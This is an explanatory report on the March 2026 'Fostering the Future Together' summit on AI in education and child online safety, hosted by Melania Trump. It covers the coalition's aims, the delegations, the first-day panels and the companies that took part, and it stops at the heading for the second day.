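# Melania Trump's "Fostering the Future Together" Summit on AI and Children, March 2026

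## What is Fostering the Future Together, and why was the summit held?

The Fostering the Future Together Global Coalition Summit was a meeting in Washington about artificial intelligence (AI) in education and the protection of children online. US first lady Melania Trump hosted it at the State Department on 24 March 2026 and at the White House on 25 March. Her guests were technology companies and first spouses, meaning the spouses or partners of heads of state or government and anyone a country sends in that role. The summit's stated purpose was to widen children's access to educational technology while protecting them from its dangers.

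Fostering the Future Together is an international coalition that the first lady announced six months before the summit, which was its first meeting. The White House expected 45 nations and 28 "tech entities" to attend (*First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together Assembles Leaders*, 2026). AP (2026) reported more than 40 countries on the opening day.

### The launch in September 2025

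Melania Trump announced the coalition on 23 September 2025 at a reception for leaders and their spouses in New York, alongside the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. She gave its mission as "to ensure that every child can flourish in the digital era". In the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches a Global Coalition for Children* (2025), her office published four objectives for an "initial phase":

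- to give priority to the personal development of children;
- to unify efforts on children, technology and education;
- to work with private companies on access to education technology, including AI, robotics and blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly);
- to exchange solutions covering both the advantages and the risks of AI.

None of the four includes a number, a date or a budget. The first two would suit almost any programme for children. The third is more specific, but it starts from technologies to supply rather than a problem in schools that they might solve. Only the fourth addresses risk.

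By March, blockchain no longer appeared among the discussion topics or product examples. The first day's discussions covered edtech (software and devices for teaching and learning), AI in education, online safety, and digital literacy, which is the ability to use digital tools, judge what they produce and recognise their risks. The White House's examples of suitable products ranged from tutoring systems to language-learning models.

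The only dated promise in the September announcement was that the first lady would host an inaugural meeting at the White House in the first quarter of 2026. The summit took place a week before the quarter ended. Her office again used the word "launches" in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Fostering the Future Together* (2026), and so did NTD's *Melania Trump Launches 45-Nation Initiative to Improve Children's Education* (2026). The coalition dates from September, though its members first met as a group in March. The administration expected a long-term agenda to follow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Melania Trump urges global first spouses to champion youth technology and education* (2026).

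In her opening remarks, the first lady asked each member to host a regional meeting, conduct a research study, form new partnerships, or work with a nearby member country after the summit. She described the coalition's "key driver" as cultivating the skills young people need in a fast-changing world, which is the official reason for the summit. The requests fit that purpose, since a gathering of spouses with no shared budget needs its members to continue the work at home.

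The summit also had a commercial side. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the published agenda as a mixture of policy roundtable and trade show. The first lady's remarks lend this some support. She commended "America's leading companies" for attending, named eight of them, and urged the visiting leaders to use the talent in the room "to accelerate your economies". The meeting almost certainly helped to promote American exports by introducing suppliers to representatives of some 45 countries, although export promotion is not among the coalition's objectives.

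### How a country joins

Membership is by invitation. The White House says on the coalition's page that an invited first spouse can answer the email in the invitation or contact the State Department. Spouses who could not come to Washington could still join and attend later events. Those who came could bring up to two representatives to the first day, which the White House called the working session. The September announcement referred to the spouses of heads of government, while the later rules also mention heads of state, a sensible change because many countries have both.

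In return, members make public commitments about what they will do in their own countries to provide advanced technology to children, teachers and parents and to protect young people online. The White House offered six examples:

- national digital literacy programmes;
- AI tutoring tools that support teachers;
- training modules for parents and teachers;
- tools for reporting online harm;
- virtual learning tools;
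- child online safety protocols.

These rules set no minimum size for a commitment, no deadline, and no procedure for checking whether anyone has carried it out. A member may make the commitment in writing or in a speech, and it may concern "ongoing efforts", so an existing government programme would qualify. Under one passage a first spouse joins by making a commitment, and under another she joins first and commits later. Membership had risen to 57 countries by September 2026, according to IANS's *Melania Trump expands child-tech coalition* (2026), but that figure is not necessarily the number of countries that have made pledges.

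Joining is free, but each country pays its own indirect costs, which the White House says include travel and the costs of the first spouse's commitments. So if a first spouse promises a national tutoring programme, her country must pay for whatever the companies do not donate.

According to the White House, major technology companies have developed suitable tools and agree to offer them to participating countries "either at no cost or very low cost". First spouses then work with their national governments to assess the products, so each country makes its own choice. The coalition's page does not list prices, which company offers which tool, or how long the offers last. Zweifel-Keegan noted before the summit that the scope of these commitments was not yet public. A free licence would cover only part of the expense of using AI in a school, which also needs devices, a reliable connection and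 teachers with time to learn the system.

### What a US first lady can and cannot do

The first lady holds no elected office, and no statute gives her power to bind the government. *The Unofficial Federal Officer*, a 2018 law review article by Megan McLaughlin, argued that Congress, presidents and courts had all avoided defining the position, leaving it with no clear role except that of the president's spouse. It added that most of those who had considered the question declined to apply a number of laws to the first lady.

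Federal law does provide her with help. The US Code, as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 105. Assistance and services for the President*, extends White House staff and services to the president's spouse "in connection with assistance provided by such spouse to the President" in carrying out his duties. A president without a spouse can designate another family member to receive the same support, according to NTUF, the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union. The White House must also report its employees' names, titles and salaries to Congress every July, which lets outsiders track the size of the first lady's staff.

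Melania Trump can hire people, invite foreign guests, publicise a cause and ask companies for favours, but she cannot conclude a treaty, spend public money on a foreign school system or order a federal agency to act. She told members at the summit that the coalition would achieve its aims partly by "sponsoring new tech-focused legislation". Only a member of Congress can introduce a federal bill, so in her case this can only mean campaigning for one. Many of her counterparts probably have similarly limited powers, which would explain why, under the coalition's rules, they go back to their governments to assess the technology.

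First ladies have nonetheless had some influence abroad. Zweifel-Keegan places the coalition in a tradition of "shadow diplomacy" and cites Eleanor Roosevelt's part in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Hillary Clinton's speech on women's rights, which put pressure on China. Clinton is the closer precedent, because Roosevelt worked on the declaration after leaving the White House, as a delegate President Truman had appointed to the United Nations, and so had a formal mandate that a first lady lacks.

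The White House promoted the summit as the first time a first lady had hosted representatives of 45 nations there in a single day. Zweifel-Keegan noted that Presidents Obama and Biden had both held Africa summits with more countries, so this summit was new in having a first lady as host and in drawing countries from a wider range of regions.

The first lady relied on the State Department to provide the building for the summit's first day and to act as the contact point for countries that wanted to join the coalition. The department also houses the Special Envoy for Best Future Generations, a US official responsible for the protection and well-being of children worldwide. Charles Harder held that post at the time of the summit, and Charity Wallace succeeded him in July 2026. In her opening remarks, the first lady thanked Harder and other officials as the coalition's "champions".

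Harder was a Los Angeles lawyer who had represented Melania Trump in her 2017 defamation case against the *Daily Mail*. Ballotpedia's *Special envoys by administration* lists him as a 2025 appointee from outside the career Foreign Service. He was appointed in June of that year, three months before the coalition existed. His brief was much broader than classroom technology. The State Department's description, copied in the OpenSanctions database, covers food security, education, healthcare, water and sanitation, child labour, trafficking, and the recruitment of children into gangs and armed conflict.

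AI is not on that list, nor was it Harder's theme when he spoke at a Capitol Hill briefing on children's aid the same month as the summit. *Investing in International Children & Youth Programs that Work* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that he called for "super schools", where children could get food and healthcare and families could have their basic needs met. He said his office was working on the idea with ambassadors from around the world. For many countries in the coalition, these basic services may be a more pressing need than AI.

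In her remarks on 24 March, the first lady also greeted several officials who do have legal powers. They included Education Secretary Linda McMahon, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US rules on children's online privacy. Any binding American follow-up would have to come from such officials or from Congress.

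### From Be Best to AI education

Melania Trump's interest in children and technology goes back to Be Best, the campaign she began in 2018, during her husband's first term. It covered children's well-being, their behaviour and safety online, and the effects of opioid abuse on families. Zweifel-Keegan remembers it mainly as a campaign against cyberbullying that promoted existing government programmes and focused on the United States.

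The first-term White House reported that Melania Trump had discussed children's problems with more than 30 foreign diplomats, heads of state or spouses, and had met major technology companies about bad behaviour online. She had therefore dealt with both groups of guests before the 2026 summit. But under Be Best she approached the companies about a problem on their platforms, whereas the coalition treats them mainly as suppliers.

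In her husband's second term, Melania Trump first returned to the issue of online harm, campaigning for the Take It Down Act, which the president signed in May 2025. The law bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown.

A second strand of work had started a month earlier, on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. He created a White House task force on AI education and instructed it to plan a Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition for students and teachers. The order also called for partnerships with AI companies and other organisations to produce teaching materials on AI for American schools. The coalition takes much the same approach abroad in its third objective.

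The first lady became the public face of this drive. She hosted a meeting of the task force at the White House on 4 September 2025, less than three weeks before she announced the coalition in New York. She later said, in remarks that Hello! printed in *First Lady Melania Trump remains 'laser-focused' as she continues her mission*, that all 50 states were taking part in the Challenge and that almost 3,000 schools had joined a White House AI workshop. Those figures do not measure what the pupils learned.

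Zweifel-Keegan concluded that safety was still a foundation of the first lady's work but no longer its focus, and that the coalition seemed likely to move the conversation "away from guardrails and toward the embrace of new technologies". The documents mostly support this. Two of the six example commitments and one of the four discussion topics concern safety. The first lady herself gave safety a larger place. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she challenged leaders to use AI to help children while preventing harm from new technologies.

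### A foster-care programme with a similar name

Fostering the Future, without the "Together", is a separate US programme for young people in or leaving foster care. Journalists have confused the two. The Washington Times called the international group Melania Trump's "Fostering the Future" coalition in its report on the summit, and NTD also used the shorter name for it.

NTD also described a November 2025 executive order called "Fostering the Future", which is part of the foster-care programme. President Trump sought to help states use scholarships funded by tax-credited donations for children in foster care, and to encourage partnerships between government agencies and faith-based organisations. A year later, the first lady and Louisiana State University set up a permanent scholarship fund for the university's students from foster care, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania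 Trump and LSU Establish $7.2 Million Fostering the Future* (2026). The fund is separate from the pledges of the coalition's member countries and companies.

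## Who attended, and who did not?

Most of the known foreign delegates were spouses of presidents and prime ministers. They came mainly from small and middle-sized countries in Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The fullest public list of nations is in the White House text of the first lady's prepared remarks of 24 March, in which she greets 43 countries and territories by name.

| Region | Countries and territories greeted |
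| --- | --- |
| Europe (15) | Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Estonia, France, Georgia, Kosovo, Lithuania, Malta, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Africa (13) | Burundi, Cabo Verde, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Seychelles, Sierra Leone |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (11) | Antigua and Barbuda, Aruba, Belize, Bolivia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
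| Middle East (2) | Israel, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia and the Pacific (2) | Bangladesh, Palau |

She does not specify in her text which of the two Congos she meant. Aruba is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, so "nations" describes the whole group only loosely.

### Were there 45 nations?

Adding the United States brings the total to 44. Saudi Arabia may be the forty-fifth. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together Assembles Leaders from 45 Nations* (2026), published before the summit, lists it with the United States in a "sampling of member nations". The first lady did not greet Saudi Arabia on 24 March, but members did not have to come to Washington, so the Saudis may have joined without attending.

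That sum also conflicts with what she told her guests the next day. "Forty-five of you have traveled from every corner of the planet," she said, according to the White House (2026). The Americans had not come from abroad, so her figure implies two more foreign delegations than she had greeted the day before. There may have been two more, or she may have been speaking loosely.

Other sources give different figures. A media aide to Nigeria's first lady, quoted by TVC News (2026), wrote that she had attended "with First Ladies of 44 nations", which makes 45 with Nigeria. The entertainment site MEAWW reported 38 countries, five fewer than Melania Trump greeted, in *Melania Trump in and out in just 7 minutes on Day 1* (2026), but did not explain where the number came from. By April, Trump spoke of leaders from "almost 50 nations" in remarks published by the White House (2026), which looks like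 rounding up rather than a new count.

News organisations and governments have named delegates from at least 24 of the 43 places on her list, and they mention unnamed representatives of others, including Burundi and Costa Rica. For the rest, her greeting is weaker evidence, because the speech was written beforehand and a delegation can drop out late. The safest figure is "more than 40 countries", which the Associated Press used on the first day. The official figure of 45 is plausible but unconfirmed.

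### Spouses, partners and a princess

The White House also described the guests as "First Spouses from 45 countries", which is not quite right. The Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen's *First Ladies and First Gentlemen gather at inaugural Fostering the Future Together* says members of royal families and other high-level representatives attended too.

Presidents' wives who attended in person included Brigitte Macron of France, Olena Zelenska of Ukraine, Diana Nausėdienė of Lithuania, Tamara Vučić of Serbia and Lucrecia Peinado of Guatemala. A caption in the Associated Press' *Melania Trump Shares the Spotlight With a Robot* (2026) lists others at the White House on the second day, including Marta Nawrocka of Poland, Fatima Maada Bio of Sierra Leone, Gertrude Mutharika of Malawi and Maricel Cohen de Mulino of Panama. Oluremi Tinubu of Nigeria also took part, as did prime ministers' wives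 such as Zubaida Rahman of Bangladesh and Diani Prince-Drew of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

At least two guests were men: Aleš Musar, the husband of Slovenia's president, and Lieutenant Colonel Prindon Sadriu, the husband of Kosovo's. Ynetnews' *Sara Netanyahu to attend first ladies summit in Washington amid war* (2026) therefore wrongly described the event as a summit for women.

Some delegates were not the wives of heads of state. Morocco sent Princess Lalla Hasnaa, a sister of King Mohammed VI, and the United Arab Emirates sent Sheikha Alyazia bint Saif Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. Mirabela Grădinaru is the unmarried partner of Romania's president. Sara Netanyahu is married to Israel's prime minister, who is not the head of state. Ynetnews reported that she is not officially first lady, but that the White House invited her because the Prime Minister's Office uses that title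 for her.

All four were eligible, since the White House's *Fostering the Future Together* page invites "First Spouses or equivalent leaders". The limit of two representatives per guest was not strictly applied, because BSS's *Zubaida Rahman meets Melania Trump, other First Ladies* (2026) lists five people with the Bangladeshi delegate: a marketing professor, the prime minister's doctor, an entrepreneur and two diplomats.

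### The large countries missing from the list

In her remarks, the first lady did not greet China, India, Japan, Germany, Britain, Brazil, Russia, Canada, Italy, Mexico or Indonesia. Besides the United States, the only member of the G7 group of rich democracies on her list was France, and the only countries among the world's ten most populous were Nigeria and Bangladesh. China and India have about a third of the world's people, so a coalition without them leaves out a large share of the children it hopes to help.

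It is unclear whether each of these countries declined an invitation or never received one. The Polish broadcaster TVP Info reported that the partners of 48 states' leaders were invited. If that is correct, and the 48 included all 43 delegations on the first lady's list, at most five invited countries stayed away. At least six of the eleven large countries named above would then not have been invited. But this relies on one broadcaster's figure, which may be an imprecise count of attendance rather than invitations.

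A country without a suitable spouse to send could still have attended, as Morocco's choice of delegate shows. A country's absence from the summit did not mean it had refused to join.

### Companies and American officials

The White House named eight of the 28 "tech entities": Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, xAI and Zoom. In her speech on the second day, the first lady listed the social network X in place of xAI. Both belong to Elon Musk's group of companies.

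A few of the other 20 participants can be guessed at. Antigua News Room's *Lady Williams Appears Alongside Melania Trump at “Fostering the Future Together” Summit* (2026) mentions that Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, was at the first day's technology exhibition. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, announced in *Fostering the Future by Equipping American Students with AI Tools* that it was taking part. The robotics company Figure AI made the humanoid robot that appeared at the White House. The White House may not have counted all three, but if it did, 17 participants are still unidentified.

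"Entities" may be the more accurate word, since the White House planned to admit "select organizations" as well as companies. They did not all have stands. BSS reported that 11 American technology companies took part in the exhibition. The Associated Press reported that companies also met the delegates over a lunch that was closed to the press. Without a full list, outsiders cannot tell which suppliers had this access to foreign delegations, or compare that access with later offers and contracts.

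The first lady greeted seven American officials by name on 24 March. Four were McMahon, Landau, Ferguson and Harder. The others were Monica Crowley, the chief of protocol, who looks after foreign dignitaries; Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations; and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Washington Times reported that Kratsios also spoke at the working session.

### Was it a record?

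The White House described the record in different ways. Its claim before the summit covered only first ladies and a single day. The headline of its 25 March release, "Convenes Record 45 Nations at the White House", dropped both limits. The body of the release called the meeting the largest international assembly that a first lady had hosted at the White House.

Read on its own, the headline is wrong, because the presidents' Africa summits that Zweifel-Keegan cited were larger. The other two statements compare the event only with those of earlier first ladies and are probably true, although the White House did not say which gathering held the previous record. However, Michelle Obama and Jill Biden co-hosted the White House dinners for the African leaders with their husbands, so Melania Trump's record is for a first lady hosting without the president.

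### What the delegations wanted

Delegates spoke more often of showing what their countries had already done, meeting other first spouses and winning support than of looking for classroom software, which few gave as their reason for the trip. Several also had diplomatic reasons to accept an invitation from the president's wife.

Zelenska used the summit to promote Ukraine's digital public services, which she said have helped the country endure the war. "Ukraine has much to share here," she told the summit, according to the President of Ukraine's *Olena Zelenska Arrived in the United States* (2026). She said Ukraine was joining to raise children's development and education "to the global level". She already had her own network as founder of the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen, whose representatives included at least eight of the Washington guests. Ukraine also had another reason to stay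 close to Melania Trump, who has worked to reunite children and families separated by the war.

Sara Netanyahu used the invitation for a four-day visit, her first public appearance abroad since the war with Iran began. Fox News (2026) reported that she met Senator Lindsey Graham, several first ladies and a large group of parents whose children serve in the Israeli army. She also held talks with technology companies, and Fox News said the visit had led to a wider dialogue with Microsoft and Meta. She said companies were interested in investing tens of millions of dollars in AI for distance learning, particularly in Israel, where the conflict has disrupted schooling. Fox News quoted no company confirming this.

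The invitation probably mattered a good deal to Georgia. It went to Tamar Bagrationi, the wife of President Mikheil Kavelashvili, whom the ruling Georgian Dream party put in office. A deputy education minister and Mariam Lashkhi, who chairs the parliamentary committee on education, came with her, according to 1TV's *Presidential Administration releases information on First Lady's participation in Global Summit*. DFWatch (2026) reported that less than three weeks earlier, Lashkhi and a party colleague had returned from another visit to Washington and declared good relations restored, while Georgia's relations with the European Union were on hold.

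The Messenger's *Kavelashvili's Wife Attends Global Summit in Washington* (2026) noted that a pro-government channel then broadcast footage of Bagrationi and Lashkhi at the State Department. The timing is consistent with Georgia having come for diplomatic recognition, but none of this proves it. Bagrationi herself counted the personal relationships formed at the summit "among the most valuable outcomes" in 1TV's *Tamar Bagrationi*.

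Romania's party looked more like a working delegation. Grădinaru introduced a vice president of UiPath, a software company founded in Romania, and the head of EDGE Institute, a think tank on digital government. The host had named only American companies, and Grădinaru added one from her own country. She told the summit that she wanted to develop "concrete initiatives" with Melania Trump and the other guests, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's de facto first lady Mirabela Grădinaru attends summit*. Romania Insider's *Romania's first lady to attend global summit hosted by Melania Trump* (2026), published on the eve of the summit, reported that her party also included presidential advisers on foreign policy and civil society.

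The smallest states were more open about needing money or attention. Lady Sandra Williams, the wife of Antigua and Barbuda's governor-general, sought partnerships that would bring "sustainable funding" to programmes for vulnerable young people. She invited Melania Trump to see H.O.W, her project for technology-based education outside the classroom. A private donor enabled two young Antiguans who helped design the project to come with her, which suggests that even the cost of attending was a burden for some members.

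Saint Kitts and Nevis's government information service, SKNIS (2026), presented Prince-Drew's attendance as part of the country's "continued engagement on the international stage". Belize's Rossana Briceño looked for ideas and possible joint projects with other first spouses, according to *Fostering the Future Together Global Coalition Summit* (2026), an account by her office, the Special Envoy for the Development of Families and Children.

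Some of the meetings with the host were brief. According to Bangladesh's official account, carried by BSS, Zubaida Rahman exchanged greetings with Melania Trump on 25 March, and the two agreed to work together for the welfare of children. The account mentions no project or date for this work. A friendly meeting at the White House may have been reason enough for the Bangladeshi government to attend.

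## What was discussed at the State Department on the first day?

Delegates used the working session mainly to describe programmes their countries already had. Melania Trump opened the session shortly after ten in the morning, and four panels followed, on AI in education, edtech tools, digital literacy and online safety. Delegates also met companies at an exhibition of American products and, according to the Associated Press, at a closed lunch.

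The White House had planned a more interactive event. Its programme described a "day-long" session of "interactive think tank discussions", in which first spouses, their senior advisers, companies and education experts would compare what worked and form partnerships. The organisers wanted delegates to take home practical methods and tools. Education Secretary Linda McMahon and other American officials led the discussions, the Washington Examiner reported, and each foreign speaker began by thanking Melania Trump.

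The U.S. Department of State's video, *First Lady Melania Trump Opens the Fostering the Future Together* (2026), lasts two hours and 38 minutes. If it covers the opening remarks and all four panels, each panel had less than 40 minutes, enough for several short speeches but little debate. Governments later published summaries of their delegates' remarks, which mention no questions or disagreements. Any detailed talks with suppliers probably took place at lunch or in the exhibition.

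Published reports identify the panels of only three speakers: Olena Zelenska on AI in education, the Dominican first lady Raquel Arbaje on edtech, and Sara Netanyahu on online safety. Zubaida Rahman of Bangladesh, Diani Prince-Drew of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Rossana Briceño of Belize also spoke during the session, on subjects that overlapped with all three education panels. The Washington Examiner listed France, Poland, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Kenya among the countries in the discussion but did not report what they contributed.

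### AI in education

Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, talked about teaching students about AI, rather than teaching with it. "Every student should learn basic foundational knowledge about AI," he said, according to The Washington Times (2026). He wanted students to know what algorithms are (the step-by-step procedures that computers follow), how machine learning works, what the technology is good for and what its limits are. Schools would introduce these ideas in steps suited to each age, from kindergarten to the end of secondary school.

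Kratsios gave the most specific description of AI teaching known from the session. The teaching he described is fairly cheap, because a class can learn what an algorithm is without an AI product or even a computer. It does require teachers who understand the subject well enough to explain it.

Zelenska was more interested in what technology could do for teaching. "Education is no longer one size fits all," she said during the AI panel, adding that Ukraine was working to integrate AI throughout the country, including in education. But most of the systems she described are digital services that do not depend on AI.

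Olena Zelenska began with Diia, the government's smartphone service. Ukrainians have used it to open businesses, receive payments and even get married, according to *Olena Zelenska presented Ukrainian digital and educational solutions at the White House* (Mikhno, 2026). Zelenska argued that the state remained available on people's phones when millions had to leave their homes and the war was destroying buildings. Similarly, a child who has fled to another region can keep the same lessons, marks and teachers if all of them are online and she has a device and a connection.

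The President of Ukraine published a summary of her speech, and Zelenska added the kindergarten figures on Facebook.

| Ukrainian programme | What it does | Reach reported in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diia | Government services on a smartphone | No figure |
| Diia.Education | Free courses in digital literacy, data skills and online safety | No figure |
| Mriia | Learning materials, timetables, messages and assessment for pupils, parents and teachers | One in four educational institutions |
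| Mriia.Preschool | A version of Mriia for kindergartens | 35 kindergartens in six regions |
| WINWIN AI Center of Excellence | A national centre, set up in 2025, that works on bringing AI into public life | No figure |

Only the last of these is an AI programme, and education is just one part of its work. Mriia puts a school's materials, schedule and marks in one place, which ordinary software can do. It could still become a good base for AI, because a tutoring program can adapt to a pupil more easily with a record of her work, and the government could quickly distribute one through a platform that already reaches a quarter of institutions. But the published accounts of the speech do not mention any AI tool that Ukrainian pupils were using in class.

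An institution "connected" to Mriia may use it for every lesson or only for timetables, and neither figure measures what children learned. The 35 kindergartens are a small trial in a country with thousands of them.

The Bangladeshi state news agency BSS reported in *Zubaida delivers speech at Washington summit at US First Lady's invitation* (2026) Rahman's view that responsible use of AI could transform education, especially in countries with too few trained teachers and resources. This goes further than the White House's example of AI tutors that "support teachers and educators", because in a school with no trained mathematics teacher, the program would have to do much of the explaining itself.

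Such a school would still need an adult who could notice when the program was wrong or a child had stopped paying attention. AI might therefore help most in schools where the teacher has limited training, rather than in schools with no teacher.

Rahman's description of current policy fits that more modest use. She said Bangladesh was giving teachers tablet computers, updating learning materials, and introducing digital curricula and multimedia lessons. Giving tablets to teachers costs far less than buying one for every pupil and leaves the teacher in charge of the lesson. Rahman did not say how many tablets the government had distributed.

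DigiBangla Tech's *AI Advocacy at Global Summit* (2026) reported that she also urged the developed world to support Bangladesh's use of AI in education. She wanted private companies and foreign partners to help train teachers, expand safe online spaces and "personalize every learning journey".

Much of her speech had little to do with technology. She described her husband's newly elected government and its "Family Card" and "Farmer Card", which provide financial support to households. She also discussed preventive healthcare and a plan to extend free education for women to postgraduate level. Like several other speakers that day, she used part of her speech to promote her country's government.

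### Edtech tools

On the edtech panel, Arbaje presented technology as one part of a wider change in Dominican schools. The country has adopted a competency-based curriculum, which sets out what pupils should be able to do. Dominican Today's *First Lady Raquel Arbaje promotes digital education at Global Coalition* (2026) lists critical thinking, problem-solving and digital skills among the curriculum's aims. Zol FM's *Raquel Arbaje afirma que el país apuesta por la tecnología* reports that she contrasted it with an older model based on memorisation.

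Schools teach technology across the whole curriculum rather than only in a separate computing class. A National Digital Education Strategy adds programmes, including robotics and English lessons for secondary pupils, and prepares students for AI and computational thinking (breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out). The country's Digital Agenda 2030 sets the broader goal of responsible digital citizenship.

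Arbaje gave the largest figure known from the education panels, but news outlets reported it differently. Dominican Today wrote that the robotics and English programmes had reached hundreds of thousands of students, while Zol FM gave the same figure for robotics alone. Neither gave a precise total, said what period it covered, or explained what counted as reaching a student, so the figure could include students who attended a single workshop.

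The Dominican plan does include teacher training, which device programmes often neglect. Before the trip, Zol FM's *Raquel Arbaje participará en encuentro global sobre el futuro de la niñez* reported that this training accompanied the use of technology across the curriculum. Arbaje also brought Ancell Scheker, the deputy education minister responsible for technical and teaching matters. An official in that job is much better placed than a first spouse to judge whether a product shown in Washington suits Dominican classrooms.

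Prince-Drew told the session that Saint Kitts and Nevis had reintroduced its One-to-One Laptop Programme, which aims to give students across the two islands access to digital learning tools. SKNIS's *First Lady Diani Prince-Drew Advocates for Children’s Digital Future at Global Summit* (2026) reports that she also cited the COVID-19 pandemic, which had shown how much access to education could depend on digital infrastructure.

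A laptop for each student is a realistic aim in a country of about 50,000 people, but it would require tens of millions of machines in Nigeria or Bangladesh. Even a small country finds it hard to sustain, because laptops break and age. Saint Kitts and Nevis had to reintroduce its programme, which means an earlier version had lapsed. Prince-Drew's non-profit, the Joy Project, also provides devices to families in need, which suggests that the public programme had left some gaps. She did not say how many laptops had been distributed or what they cost.

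### Digital literacy

Some of the presentations were general, including Briceño's. She described the education ministry's programmes to expand children's access to technology in Belize. Her office, the Special Envoy for the Development of Families and Children, published an account of the speech without naming any of the programmes or saying how many schools or children they served, so it is unclear whether Belize was supplying devices, connecting schools to the internet or doing something else.

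The account is clearer about the principle behind the programmes. "When we invest in digital access, we must also invest in digital literacy," Briceño said. She likewise linked innovation to safety, and opportunity to the children it might leave behind. The reasoning is sound, because a child with an internet connection can reach a good lesson, a false answer and a dangerous stranger through the same screen. The more access children have, the more they need to be able to judge what they find.

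Under that principle, a ministry that bought tablets for schools would also have to pay for lessons in using them, settings and rules to protect pupils, and extra help for children in remote or poor areas. Belize's programmes may do all of this. Comparing spending on devices with spending on training and support would show whether they do, but Briceño's office gave neither amount.

Prince-Drew made much the same argument, saying, "Access alone is not enough." Saint Kitts and Nevis had expanded internet access through community centres, which gave young people a safe place to use educational material. It also ran digital literacy programmes for students, parents and teachers. Including parents makes sense because children spend much of their time online at home, where schools have little influence.

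Prince-Drew wanted young people to be "creators, innovators, and responsible digital citizens" as well as consumers of technology. She gave the example of the St Kitts and Nevis Robotics Association, which was helping to lead the development of a national digital health information system. This is impressive for an organisation that grew out of young people's interest in robotics, but it probably involves a small group of talented enthusiasts, and everyone else still needs basic digital literacy.

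Ukraine's Diia.Education has the most clearly described course content of the three countries' literacy programmes. It offers free teaching in data skills, online safety and "cyber hygiene" (everyday habits such as using strong passwords). But the Ukrainian presidency described it as a service for people in general, so it may be more useful to parents and teachers than to young children.

None of these speakers is on record as giving test results, or even the number of people who had completed a literacy course. Test results would be fairly easy to collect. A school could show pupils a mixture of true and false claims, some written by AI, and compare how well they told them apart before and after the lessons.

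### What did the companies show?

Rahman and her delegation visited the exhibition, but BSS described the 11 companies' products only as innovative technologies and applications for children's education. One exhibitor was Starlink, whose satellite service could connect remote schools. No public list identifies the others or what they demonstrated.

The White House had said beforehand that it wanted a mixture of suppliers, from specialised learning companies to hardware makers. The eight companies it named publicly are mostly large firms with much broader businesses. Google and Microsoft sell widely used school software, but Palantir is best known for analysing data for governments and companies. Any specialised edtech firms must have been among the participants the White House did not name.

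The Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen reported that representatives of Google, Meta, OpenAI and X also took part in panel discussions about improving access to education while protecting children's rights and well-being. It did not quote any of them.

The trade association NetChoice published its own case for the coalition. It suggested that children could use AI at home to develop "everything from movie scripts to fashion designs", which would help them control technology at work instead of being replaced by it. It also supported a digital curriculum in American schools and asked Congress to offer grants for it. Such grants could help pupils and also pay for technology companies' products.

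NetChoice supported its optimism with examples from cancer screening, farming and self-driving cars, but gave no results from schools. Even if a system detects tumours well, that does not show whether a chatbot can teach fractions, so delegates would have needed separate evidence for the educational products.

The lunch may have been the most useful part of the day for countries choosing software if the companies privately gave delegates trial results, prices and terms for handling children's data. Demonstrations alone would have shown delegates what the products could do when a salesperson ran them, which is a poor guide to how they work in a crowded classroom.

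### The first lady's requests to members

Melania Trump opened by asking members for regional meetings, research studies and partnerships. She left the details to them and did not suggest a research question or set a date for any of the work. The Washington Times reported that she also encouraged them to share their research findings with one another. In her prepared remarks, which the White House published, she described the coalition's platform as a "capability multiplier", meaning that members would achieve more together than separately. The next day she also asked them to draft legislation and form committees.

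Research is arguably the most valuable of these requests, because the speakers could say little about results. Some of their programmes would be good subjects. Researchers could compare pupils at the quarter of Ukraine's institutions that had joined Mriia with similar pupils at the rest. They would have to account for the fact that better-equipped schools may have joined first, and that the war has affected regions very differently. The fairest method would be to choose by lottery which schools join next, then compare them with those still waiting.

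Regional meetings could offer more practical help. Saint Kitts and Nevis and Belize, both small, English-speaking Caribbean countries, could share teaching materials or negotiate with a supplier together. Buying together might get them better terms than either could get alone. Partnerships with companies are easier to announce than research, but a government that signs one before testing the product may find it hard to change suppliers later.

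### The seven-minute appearance

The first lady did not stay for the panels. She arrived at 10:01 and left at 10:08, according to a pool report, which one journalist writes for the rest of the press, cited by MEAWW. The Washington Examiner also reported that she stayed about seven minutes and skipped the discussions and the networking.

Atlanta Black Star's *‘Seriously?’: Melania Trump Faces Explosive Backlash After Inviting 45 Nations* collected angry reactions from social media. One person called the event a "publicity stunt" and said the first lady had given it only seven minutes. Others said someone with a background in education, such as Jill Biden, should have led it, or pointed out that President Trump was dismantling the Department of Education. Several mocked Melania Trump's accent, which is irrelevant to the coalition's merits. The article quoted no delegates, so it is not evidence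 that her guests felt slighted.

Melania Trump's spokesperson, Nick Clemens, told the Associated Press that she looked forward to hosting the group at the White House on Wednesday. MEAWW quoted a spokesperson as saying the first lady would host the "full session Roundtable" there. Neither statement explained why she had left on Tuesday.

The published programme gives each side some support. According to the programme, Melania Trump would "host" the working session, which normally means more than opening it. But the session's stated purpose was to equip the first spouses' representatives, and the spouses' own discussion was reserved for the second day. Her departure probably made little difference to the panels, since McMahon and other officials were there to lead them, but she missed hearing Zelenska, Arbaje and the others describe the programmes she was asking them to build on.

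## What happened at the White House on the second day?

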